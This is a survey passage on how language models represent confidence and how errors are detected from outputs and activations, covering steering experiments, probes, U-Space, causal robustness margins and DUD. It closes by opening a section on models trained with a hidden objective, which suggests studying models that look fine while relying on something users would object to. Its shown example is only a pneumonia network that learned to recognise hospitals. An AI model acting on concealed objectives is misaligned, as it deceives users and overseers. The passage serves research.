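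A second group, token frequency neurons, adjusts confidence by pushing the model's output towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text. When a model has little information about the next token, its predictions move towards these frequencies, so "the" becomes likelier and rare names less likely. One token frequency neuron in Pythia 410M lowers the model's confidence by promoting rare tokens and suppressing common ones. This brings the output closer to the real frequencies because the model tends to predict common tokens more often than they occur.

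### Confidence stored just after the answer

Entropy neurons affect the probabilities of the next token. A model could use a different process to put its confidence into words when a user asks how sure it is. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests two hypotheses about this process. The model might compute its confidence only when asked, from the question and its answer. Or it might evaluate the answer automatically, store the result and retrieve it on request.

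The test works because a transformer processes each token using only that token and earlier ones. The prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a newline, and then instructions to rate the answer, ending in a colon. After the colon, the model chose a rating such as "Almost certain". At the newline, nothing in the text so far indicates that a rating will be needed, so the request cannot have produced any usable confidence signal already present there.

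The researchers mainly studied Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions:

- **Steering:** They calculated the difference between the average activations for high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Adding this vector at the newline raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered the confidence. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, it was strongest in layers 30 to 35. At the token right after the newline, the vector did nothing.
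- **Patching:** They replaced the answer's tokens with an average, which reduced the stated confidence to the lowest rating. Restoring the original activation at the newline, in a single layer, recovered part of the confidence. Restoring it at the colon recovered nearly all of it, but only in later layers.
- **Swapping:** They copied the newline activation from a low-confidence answer into the prompt for a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and the answer were unchanged. Swaps between two high-confidence answers had less effect, so the activation carries information about confidence and not only about the answer's content.
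- **Blocking:** They prevented the colon from attending to the question and answer. The first token of the rating changed in about 10% of cases, no more than when they blocked an irrelevant token. With a shorter prompt, preventing the colon from attending to the newline changed it in about 21%.

These results favour storage, because a model that worked out its confidence on request should have struggled without access to the question and answer. But the rating's first token stayed the same in about four fifths of cases even when the colon could not attend to the newline. With the original prompt, blocking that connection had no effect, probably because the information could also travel through the roughly one hundred instruction tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues describe retrieval as the main route and allow that there may be others.

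The stored signal also contains information beyond how probable the answer was. Six measures calculated from the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the newline explained 38%. Steering at the token just before the answer, where the model computes the answer's first token, did not affect stated confidence. Stated confidence therefore seems to reflect an evaluation of the finished answer. This may be one reason why it can be much better or much worse than entropy at detecting errors, depending on the model.

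The main findings held for Gemma on maths and exam questions, and for Qwen 2.5 7B. They mostly held for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, but replacing the newline activation alone did not disrupt its rating, because the model's written reasoning contained the same information.

### How a model judges its own answers

In a follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to trivia questions and asked whether they were correct. The model labelled 98% of the right answers correct, but also 68% of the wrong ones.

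A probe on the newline activation predicted which wrong answers the model would approve, with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of output-level measures. The probe only weakly predicted which rejected answers the model would correct (0.614), but the output-level measures did no better than chance. The activation therefore helps explain the model's verdict on its own answer, including when that verdict is wrong.

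Interventions showed that the newline activation can influence the model's verdict on its answer, but the model does not need it to reach one. Corrupting the answer's tokens removed the model's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and restoring the newline activation in one layer recovered about 74% of that ability. But replacing that activation with an average, while leaving everything else intact, had almost no effect, because the last token of the answer carried much of the same information.

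### Confidence as a cause of abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked whether models act on their confidence when nobody asks them to state it. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B 1,000 difficult factual questions, each with four options. The experiment had four phases:

1. The model answered each question. The researchers recorded the probability of its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy, as its "calibrated confidence". In a separate run, they asked how confident it was.
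2. The model answered the same questions with a fifth option, which meant abstaining.
3. The researchers repeated the second phase with Gemma on 500 of the questions while steering its activations.
4. They told the model to abstain whenever its confidence was below a certain threshold, and varied the threshold.

GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first phase. In the second, it abstained on 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the rest rose to 69.1%. Its confidence in the first phase predicted when it would abstain much better than the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. With difficulty held at its average, the fitted rule is approximately

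P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^((c − 77)/20))

where c is the calibrated confidence in percent. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%. At 67% it abstained 62% of the time, and at 87% it still abstained 38% of the time. This is a gentle slope, and confidence alone left much of the behaviour unexplained. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the model based on it scored 0.11.

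In the third phase, the researchers calculated the difference between Gemma's average activations on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, then steered the model by adding or subtracting this vector in the middle layers. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

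The vector was at most 6% as long as the residual stream, whereas the one that Ferrando and colleagues added to Gemma 2 was about twice as long as the stream. The effect of the smaller vector is better evidence of how a model ordinarily works.

Two problems remain in interpreting the result. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so their vector may contain part of the decision to abstain as well as the confidence behind it. They also estimated that 67% of the steering effect came from a shift of probability from the fifth option, abstaining, to the others, and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision. But Gemma always picked the most probable option, so shifting probability away from abstaining is nearly the same thing as making the model abstain less, rather than a separate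 cause of it.

The instructions also warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. A model could therefore have abstained because it was confident that all four options were wrong.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and state their confidence without any mention of abstaining. The models later chose between showing the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". For Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran built a steering vector from the difference between activations just after answers with high and low stated confidence. He then removed the part it shared with a similar vector for calibrated confidence. Steering towards low confidence with the remainder still made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model abstained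 on only about 15% of questions without steering.

### Following an instructed threshold

In the fourth phase of the earlier experiment, the models abstained more often as the threshold rose, and confidence in the first phase still predicted which questions they would skip. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

T = 1.8 × c − 97.6

At a confidence of 80%, this gives a threshold of about 46%. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have kept answering until the threshold reached 80%. GPT-4o was far more cautious than instructed, and it weighted its own confidence nearly twice as heavily as the threshold. In Gemma, the corresponding weight was 0.66.

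The wording of the prompt can also matter a lot, as it did for Gemma. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. With that prompt, confidence predicted Gemma's behaviour as it did in the other models. Confidence therefore predicts abstention once a prompt gets the model to abstain, but a user with a different prompt might see little of this relationship.

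### Confidence that is only weakly related to being right

Even if confidence makes a model abstain, in these experiments it was often a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues trained probes on Gemma's activations from just before it answered. The probes explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in calibrated confidence, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.59. Calibrated confidence itself had an AUROC of 0.62.

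In all four models, stated confidence was worse than calibrated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. But adding it to calibrated confidence improved predictions of when the models would abstain. Stated confidence evidently carries information about the decision to abstain that has little to do with accuracy.

Kumaran's later study measured this in eight models, four of them reasoning models, by comparing how well stated confidence predicted abstention with how well it predicted correctness on each set of questions. The AUROC was higher for abstention by 0.16 on average. For calibrated confidence, the two AUROCs were about equal. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe just after the answer predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, although the prompt had not yet mentioned abstaining. A probe for correctness at the same position had an AUROC of 0.66. The two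 probes used almost perpendicular directions, so information about whether the model would abstain was largely separate from information about whether its answer was correct.

Stated confidence could predict abstention better than correctness even if it were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model abstained whenever its confidence fell below 60%, confidence would predict abstention perfectly, but it would predict correctness only as well as the estimate allowed. To rule out this explanation, Kumaran took four models without extended reasoning and removed the part of stated confidence that calibrated confidence could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than guessing, with a median of 0.49.

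This argument assumes that calibrated confidence captures most of the model's evidence about whether its answer is right. The assumption is weaker for reasoning models, whose uncertainty is spread over a long chain of text rather than concentrated in one answer token. With that reservation, it is plausible that, as Kumaran concludes, stated confidence is closer to a model's tendency to keep its answer than to an estimate that the answer is true. That would make it more useful for explaining why a model abstained and less useful as a warning to the user.

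### A circuit that inflates stated confidence

Training a language model to follow instructions often makes it overconfident. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counted 1,366 confident factual errors in Mistral 7B and 2,061 in Qwen3-14B after such training, whereas such errors were rare in the base models. Entropy neurons are probably not responsible, because *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that they were much the same before and after training.

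In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that make a model state high confidence in a wrong answer. They tested two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, on factual questions from three datasets, PopQA, MMLU and NQ-Open. The models answered each question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99.

To trace confidence inside the model, the researchers measured it before the model wrote its rating. They subtracted the average logit of low ratings, such as 10 and 20, from the average logit of high ones, such as 80 and 90. They then replaced each wrong answer in the prompt with the right one. In many cases, the model's confidence was much lower for the right answer than for its own wrong answer. The researchers used these cases to estimate how much each connection in the model contributed to the inflated rating.

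About 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, were enough to reproduce at least 70% of the effect. Removing them from the full model eliminated 74 to 79% of the effect. The most important components were mainly in the middle and later layers and were largely the same for all three sets of questions. The circuit has few connections, but many of its components are whole MLP layers, each with thousands of neurons, so it shows where the inflated confidence comes from but not what the individual neurons contribute.

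Zhao and colleagues then steered the ten most important components away from overconfidence while the model gave its rating. The table compares the resulting expected calibration error with that of Platt scaling, a standard method that corrects the stated numbers with a simple formula fitted to labelled examples. Lower values are better.

| Model and questions | Before | Best steering | Platt scaling |
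|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Llama, NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.036 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Qwen, NQ-Open | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.016 |

Steering greatly improved calibration, reducing the error on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Platt scaling did better in all four comparisons without changing the model's internals. Zhao and colleagues value the improvement from steering because it confirms that these components cause the inflated ratings, and they did not aim to outperform Platt scaling.

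A low calibration error does not guarantee that the ratings are informative. For Llama on PopQA, replacing the components' activations with averages gave the lowest calibration error, 0.018, but a Brier score of 0.161. The Brier score also gets worse when a model fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. Moderate steering gave a higher calibration error, 0.063, but a better Brier score, 0.146. Replacing the activations had apparently also removed some useful information.

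In one control, the researchers replaced Qwen's wrong answers with other text. For example, Qwen had answered "architect" when asked for the occupation of Henry Feilden, who was a politician. The replacements were the correct answer, another wording of it, a plausible but wrong answer such as "priest", and an unrelated phrase such as "board game". All of them lowered the confidence measure by similar amounts, between 7.7 and 8.7, and pointed to mostly the same components. The circuit therefore does not detect whether an answer is true, and in these cases the model was confident in its wrong answers because they were its own.

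The researchers also traced the circuit that Qwen used to recall the answers. Of its ten most important components, only about three were also among the ten most important in the circuit that inflates the model's stated confidence. The two circuits are therefore largely separate.

### Why a model abstains and why it prefers an answer

One question in the abstention experiment asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The correct option was Michael Sugeno, and the most similar wrong one was Kazuo Tanaka. If GPT-4o picks Tanaka with 60% confidence, then abstains when given the option, its confidence is a good part of the explanation for why it abstained instead of naming Tanaka. Under the fitted rule, the chance of abstaining is 70% at that confidence and 29% at 95% confidence. This explanation is contrastive, identifies what would have changed the outcome, and is supported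 by interventions in another model.

GPT-4o's confidence does not explain why it preferred Tanaka to Sugeno, because a confidence of 60% in Sugeno would have led to the same chance of abstaining. The level of confidence also needs an explanation. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues traced the stored signal back to the tokens of the answer, but not to the facts or features that make the signal high or low.

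Models also decline to answer for reasons other than low confidence. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies of these other causes. In one, a very small number of neurons represented whether a question was ambiguous, and changing their activations made the model output a clarifying question. Others examined refusals of harmful requests, which depend on a different direction in the activations. A model can refuse such a request even when it could answer correctly. Researchers therefore need to check that a change in confidence would have reversed an abstention before attributing it to low confidence.

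The interventions described here require access to a model's activations. All of them used open models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Gemma 4 (31 billion), and most involved next-token prediction or short answers to factual questions. For GPT-4o, the evidence that confidence drives abstention comes from its behaviour and from changes to its instructions.

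## Predicting wrong answers from outputs and from internal activations

Confidence inside a model can make it abstain, but most users just want to know whether to believe its answer. Software can estimate this from the model's output, as semantic entropy does, or from its activations. Several research groups have tested both kinds of method on the same questions. The methods that use activations usually detect more of the errors, and some need very little computation, but few explain the errors they detect.

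### Estimating semantic entropy from a single answer

Semantic entropy takes a lot of computation because the model has to answer every question about ten extra times. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a Bayesian estimate that performed as well with 41% fewer answers on average, which would mean about six instead of ten.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, removed the extra answers altogether. They trained a probe to estimate semantic entropy from the activations behind one answer:

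1. The model answers a question with its likeliest tokens, and the software stores the activations, h, at either the last token of the question or the last token of the answer.
2. The model answers the same question ten more times with random sampling, and the software calculates the semantic entropy.
3. The researchers divide the questions into two groups, high and low entropy, at the threshold that makes each group as uniform as possible.
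4. They fit weights w and a constant b so that 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b))) estimates the probability that a question belongs to the high group.

The repeated sampling is needed only to train the probe, and training doesn't require knowing the right answers. On short answers, the probe separated high from low semantic entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. It did almost as well before the model had written its first token.

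Kossen and colleagues compared a probe trained to predict semantic entropy with one trained directly on right and wrong answers, to see how well each detected wrong answers. The two performed about equally well on the kinds of question used in training. On new kinds of question, the entropy probe's AUROC was higher by 0.02 to 0.11. They attribute this to semantic entropy being a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the world. A probe trained on correctness might learn which subjects the model is bad at, which doesn't help with different subjects. The entropy probe still detected fewer errors than semantic entropy calculated from ten of the model's actual answers.

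### Invented names in long answers

Short trivia answers are convenient for research, but people often ask chatbots for several paragraphs, which can mix true and false details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token while the model writes.

The probes' training data consisted of long model-written answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each of these details and labelled it as supported or not. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84% of them. In a test with deliberately planted errors, the labelling procedure found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The labels are therefore noisy, which affects both the probes' training and their scores.

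The simplest version is a linear probe on a layer near the end of the model. A name's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. A stronger version also trains a small set of extra weights inside the model. These weights can alter what the model writes, so the researchers recommend a penalty that keeps its output close to the original. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROCs were:

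| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with extra weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical answers | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Trivia | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Maths problems | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The advantage is largest on long answers, for which Obeso and colleagues had to adapt semantic entropy. The maths results are more surprising, because the training data contained no maths problems. But the probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the entropy measures used none, so the table can't show how much of the advantage comes from looking inside the model. On trivia questions with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, plain token entropy outperformed the linear probe, scoring 0.938 compared with 0.918, while semantic entropy scored 0.910.

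Even the best probes are not yet reliable enough for important decisions. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the supported details in a long text, they find about 70% of the invented ones. In a text with 80 supported details and 20 invented ones, a reader would see 22 warnings, 8 of them false, and 6 invented details would go unmarked. The researchers also had the software stop an answer and abstain as soon as one token's score was too high. This made the remaining answers more accurate, but substantially reducing the false answers also removed about half of the correct ones.

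### An accurate probe can be as opaque as the model

A linear probe on the internal activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model consists of 8,192 weights and a constant. Anyone can read these numbers, but they are about as uninformative as the model's own parameters, so the probe is itself a black box, though a much smaller one. A user who sees a high score next to a name learns that the name is probably false, but not why the model wrote it or what would have made the model write something else.

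A probe may respond to something other than uncertainty. In one of the datasets that Kossen and colleagues used, many questions have a yes-or-no answer, and these tend to have low semantic entropy because few meanings are possible. The probe for Llama 2 7B did very well on this dataset even in the model's earliest layers, and the researchers suspect that it had mainly learned to recognise yes-or-no questions. A probe can predict semantic entropy this way without detecting what makes the model unsure about a particular gene.

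A further difficulty is that a probe can detect invented names without any access to the process that produced them. Obeso and colleagues fed text written by one model into another and used the second model's probe to look for invented names. The AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe judged its own model's text. The second model took no part in writing the text, so its activations cannot contain the writer's uncertainty. Its probe must rely on clues in the text and on the second model's own knowledge. One company could use this method to monitor another's model.

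A signal can also be present without being necessary to the model. For example, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues predicted Gemma's verdicts on its own answers from an activation that the model didn't need.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Building probes from labelled features could remedy the problem of unlabelled weights. If a detector used one feature for unfamiliar names and another for missing dates, people could see what had triggered a warning. Sparse autoencoders supply such features, but two results from 2025 disappointed researchers hoping to use them in probes.

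Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders by trying to detect harmful intent in kinds of user request that the training data did not contain. Ordinary linear probes did extremely well, and probes restricted to autoencoder features did worse. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared methods on 113 datasets, including cases with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or a distribution shift. Autoencoder features sometimes gave the best results on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of standard methods brought no consistent improvement.

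Part of the reason is probably that a linear probe can use any direction in the activations, whereas a probe on autoencoder features loses whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found in 2026 that neurons chosen by their labels usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers. None of these studies was mainly about models' own factual errors, so they are indirect evidence here.

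Kenny Peng and colleagues replied in 2025 that these results concern detecting known concepts, while sparse autoencoders are a tool for discovering unknown ones. To train a probe, a researcher must already know what to look for and have labelled examples of it. An autoencoder produces its dictionary without labels, and researchers can then search the dictionary for concepts that nobody had thought to test for.

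The feature that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2B was a mediocre error detector, but it responded to texts about undisclosed information, which suggests what the model might be representing when it is about to make a mistake. A plain probe with a better AUROC would not have provided that hypothesis. This is a reasonable defence of studying such features, provided that researchers test the hypotheses by intervening on the model.

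### U-Space and four kinds of doubt

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, obtain labelled directions without an autoencoder and without examples of right and wrong answers. They begin with words:

1. They take published lists of words that express doubt or certainty and sort them into four categories: ambiguity ("unclear"), incompleteness ("unknown"), conflicting evidence ("contradictory") and general uncertainty ("doubtful").
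2. They use the Jacobian lens to find the direction in the residual stream that tends to make the model produce each word, at a layer two thirds of the way through the model.
3. In each category, they subtract the average direction of the certainty words from that of the doubt words. They then adjust the four results to make them perpendicular.
4. They project the activations at each token onto the four directions, which gives a map of the kinds of doubt along the whole answer.

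To get a single score for a reasoning model, they use the activations at the token that ends its written reasoning. They rescale the four projections so that their squares add up to one, which gives a₁ to a₄, and calculate

A = √(Σ ln²(1 + e^(2aᵢ)))

The final score is A multiplied by the average token entropy of the reasoning. If the activations point equally towards all four kinds of doubt, each aᵢ is 0.5 and A is 2.63. If they point equally away from all four, A is 0.63, so the same entropy gives a score about a quarter as high. Because of the rescaling, A depends only on direction, so a weak signal of doubt raises the score as much as a strong one in the same direction.

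Braun and colleagues tested the score on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, which cover exam questions in many subjects, olympiad maths, graduate-level problems and trivia. They had to deal with a complication: models tend to write more before a wrong answer. Simply counting the tokens gave an average AUROC of 0.686, slightly better than semantic entropy at 0.678. The researchers therefore also compared only answers of similar length, with these results:

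| Model | Average token entropy | Semantic entropy | A only | A × average token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.661 | 0.658 | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.689 | 0.686 | 0.667 | 0.710 |
| Magistral Small | 0.626 | 0.635 | 0.676 | 0.683 |

Including the four directions adds about 0.02 to the AUROC of token entropy on two models and 0.06 on the third, a modest but consistent improvement. For Gemma on the exam questions, computing the combined score added less than a thousandth of a second per question, while semantic entropy added at least 55.6 seconds on a high-end graphics processor. The score also had an AUROC of 0.686 on the 77% of Gemma's answers whose reasoning contained none of the doubt words, so it does more than detect hedging in the text.

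Matching by length is the right way to test whether a method detects something other than length. But users can take length into account, so the unmatched results matter in practice. Without matching, the combined score was best on Qwen, but on Magistral it reached 0.657, below the 0.678 from counting tokens.

U-Space generally did better than trained probes on unfamiliar questions. Linear probes scored 0.75 to 0.81 on the benchmark that supplied their labels but only 0.62 to 0.66 on the others. A simpler trained method, which uses the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers, held up much better. On new benchmarks and without length matching, it performed about as well as U-Space on Gemma, better on Magistral and worse on Qwen.

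The map over tokens comes closest to an explanation because it is meant to show where doubt arises and what kind it is. When asked whether Hamlet was left-handed and whether he loved Ophelia, Qwen answered that Shakespeare never specifies Hamlet's handedness, and that Hamlet did love Ophelia but cruelly rejected her. The map labelled the first part of the answer as incompleteness and the contrast between love and cruelty as conflicting evidence, as a person might.

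The evidence that such labels are right in general is weaker. The researchers wrote many of the example questions to provoke a particular kind of doubt. The version of the map in the Hamlet example shows only each category's share, so it assigns a kind of doubt to every token, even when the model is confident.

A better test used pairs of nearly identical prompts. In one prompt, a morning van holds 40 crates, an evening van holds 64, and "it" is three quarters full. The other prompt specifies which van. Braun and colleagues averaged the difference in Qwen's activations over twelve such pairs and used the Jacobian lens to translate the result into tokens. The words "ambiguous" and "ambiguity" were among the top five of nearly 250,000 tokens, although neither appeared in the prompts. Pairs for the other categories also produced fitting words. The model therefore seems to represent these distinctions,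 but not as cleanly as four perpendicular directions suggest. The directions for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence obtained from these pairs were only about 50 to 60 degrees apart.

### The smallest push that changes an answer

Another way to look for uncertainty inside a model is to disturb its activations and see whether the answer survives. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, define the causal robustness margin as the size of the smallest intervention that changes the answer:

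R*(x) = min { m(I) : f with intervention I gives a different answer to x than f does }

Here f is the model, x is the question and m(I) is the size of intervention I. Nobody can try every possible intervention, so the researchers try one kind:

1. They apply the Jacobian lens to the last token of the prompt in each of the last ten layers, and pick the token that is top of the list in the most layers.
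2. They push the activations in all ten layers towards or away from that token's direction.
3. They increase the push from 1% of the activations' own length to 50%, in steps of one percentage point, until the answer changes its meaning.

If an answer first changes at 3%, its margin is 0.03. A small margin suggests that the model was close to giving another answer.

When the chosen token is also the first token of the answer, a push away from it lowers its logit until the runner-up's logit is higher. Suppose each step of 0.01 reduces the answer's lead by 0.2. A lead of 1 then gives a margin of 0.05, and a lead of 4 gives a margin of 0.20. In such cases, the margin would mostly measure the gap between the top two logits, which is available from the output without any intervention. The margin tended to be smaller when token entropy was higher, but the strength of this relationship varied a lot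 between models and datasets.

Komanduri and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B on five datasets. Right answers had larger margins on average than wrong ones in every case. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to combine the margin with token entropy. These are the AUROCs for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the three models:

| Questions | Margin only | Token entropy only | Both |
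|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.735 | 0.813 | 0.828 |
| Facts about people and things (PopQA) | 0.701 | 0.817 | 0.828 |
| Science (SciQ) | 0.671 | 0.695 | 0.724 |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 0.629 | 0.687 | 0.668 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.576 | 0.515 | 0.570 |

The margin improved detection by 0.01 to 0.05 on four of the datasets and made it slightly worse on the medical exams. It was least useful on its own for common misconceptions, where even wrong answers were hard to change. Semantic entropy has the same weakness with consistent errors.

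The gains were larger when the researchers added the margin to a measure of how often ten sampled answers agree. For Gemma on trivia, the AUROC rose from 0.653 to 0.752. But token entropy alone, which takes less computation, reached 0.783 on the same questions. The search for the margin is also slow because each step requires a new answer in both directions. Llama's correct trivia answers had an average margin of 0.15, and finding a margin of that size takes about 30 new answers, three times as many as semantic entropy usually needs.

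### Margins after a model learns new facts

If the margin measures how firmly a model holds a fact, teaching the model that fact should increase the margin. Komanduri and colleagues trained each model on questions and answers they derived from Wikipedia about the people and things in one set of PopQA questions. A control set covered people and things left out of this training.

| Model | Accuracy on taught facts | Change in margin, taught | Change in margin, control |
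|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.1% to 55.4% | +0.018 | −0.006 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.0% to 32.8% | +0.018 | +0.016 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6.1% to 43.0% | +0.007 | −0.002 |

Llama and Gemma behaved as predicted. In Qwen, the margin rose almost as much on the control questions as on the taught ones, although accuracy on the control questions rose only from 5.1% to 6.1%. The training apparently made Qwen's answers harder to change whether or not it had learned anything about the subject. Still, on the taught subjects, Qwen's margin rose from 0.029 to 0.063 for answers that changed from wrong to right, but only from 0.030 to 0.040 for those that stayed wrong. A larger margin after training is therefore some evidence that a model has learned a fact, but part of the increase can have another cause.

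### DUD and the separate roles of attention and MLPs

Bu, Xia and colleagues (2026) observe in *DUD* that attention brings in information from the context, while MLPs supply much of what a model has memorised. They expect errors when the two conflict, for example when a passage contradicts a stored fact. Methods that use only the sum of both contributions could miss such a conflict.

They first run the model normally and record the probability of its answer. They then add random noise to the input, which usually lowers that probability. Finally, they repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring the original output of one attention block or one MLP:

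restoration score = (P_restored − P_noisy) / (P_clean − P_noisy)

If the probability is 0.8 normally, 0.3 with noise and 0.5 after restoring one MLP, the score is 0.4. Most scores were negative, meaning that restoring one component in an otherwise corrupted model tended to make the answer even less likely. Bu and colleagues interpret a large drop as a sign that the answer depends on a fragile balance between components.

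Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so each answer yields 64 scores. A small four-layer neural network uses these scores to predict whether the answer is wrong. Across three models and four datasets, its AUROC was 0.80 to 0.95, compared with 0.70 to 0.77 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy probes did worse than sampled semantic entropy in nine of the 12 model-dataset pairs.

These are some of the best results for any method that uses activations, and they held up fairly well when the researchers trained the classifier on one dataset and tested it on another. Unlike semantic entropy, however, the classifier learned from labelled answers. The researchers also compared the two methods without combining them, so nobody knows how much DUD would add to an output-level measure. DUD requires 66 runs per answer on Llama, although each run processes an existing answer rather than writing a new one.

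The evidence for a conflict between memory and context is weaker than the evidence that the scores predict errors. On one dataset, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.914 with the attention scores alone, 0.897 with the MLP scores alone and 0.949 with both, so most of its performance did not require comparing the two. In one layer of the model, 16.8% of answers were wrong when both scores were in their normal range and 72.0% when both were unusual. This is consistent with a conflict, but also with a general instability that affects all components.

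### What the interventions establish

U-Space, the causal robustness margin and DUD all involve changing something inside a model, and the word "causal" appears in the description of two of them. Whether they identify the cause of an error depends on what the researchers changed and what they then observed.

Obeso and colleagues found that their probes for invented names correlate with errors, but they did not test what happens when the activations change. Kossen and colleagues changed the input by giving Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer. The model's average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's estimates fell too. This is evidence that the probe follows the model's uncertainty in a new situation, but it does not show that the model uses the direction the probe found.

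Braun and colleagues steered a model, Qwen3.5, along their four directions. In their examples, pushes of 3 to 17% of the activations' length could make it hesitate over simple questions. The directions can therefore cause hesitation, at least in this model, but explaining a particular wrong answer would require showing that the doubt shown on the map contributed to that answer and that removing the doubt would have changed what the model wrote.

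The margin shows that a push of a certain size in a certain direction would change an individual answer. This explains what would have altered the output, but only in terms of activations. The direction comes from a word that the model was already inclined to produce, and the margin does not show where that inclination came from. In DUD, the restored components change the probability of the answer, but only in a model full of noise. The classifier then predicts errors from those changes using a correlation it learned from examples.

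Suppose a model names Houston as the capital of Texas. Any of these methods might flag the error, but to explain it, researchers would have to find the activations that led to Houston and show that changing them produces Austin. Arora and colleagues came closer to such an explanation with some of the simplest tools available. They steered the neurons that represented a state, and the model named a different capital.

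## A model trained with a hidden objective

People also want to know how a model arrives at answers that look fine, because it can be confident and do well in ordinary tests while basing its answers on something its users would object to if they knew.

### An X-ray network that recognised hospitals

An early example comes from medicine. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, then tested them on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. The network trained on both sources had these AUROCs for detecting pneumonia:

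| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did better on the two hospitals together than on either one alone because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. At those rates, about 92% of the test images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH. If each image with pneumonia is paired with each image without it, a program that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets about 73% of the pairs right. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital, and the program gets half of these right by chance. Its AUROC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25/2 = 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a ranking of this kind.

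A separate network identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

The researchers tested whether the pneumonia networks used such clues by changing how common pneumonia was in the training images from each hospital. When pneumonia was equally common in both, the AUROC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 99% of the cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This is good evidence that the imbalance caused the difference, because the researchers changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

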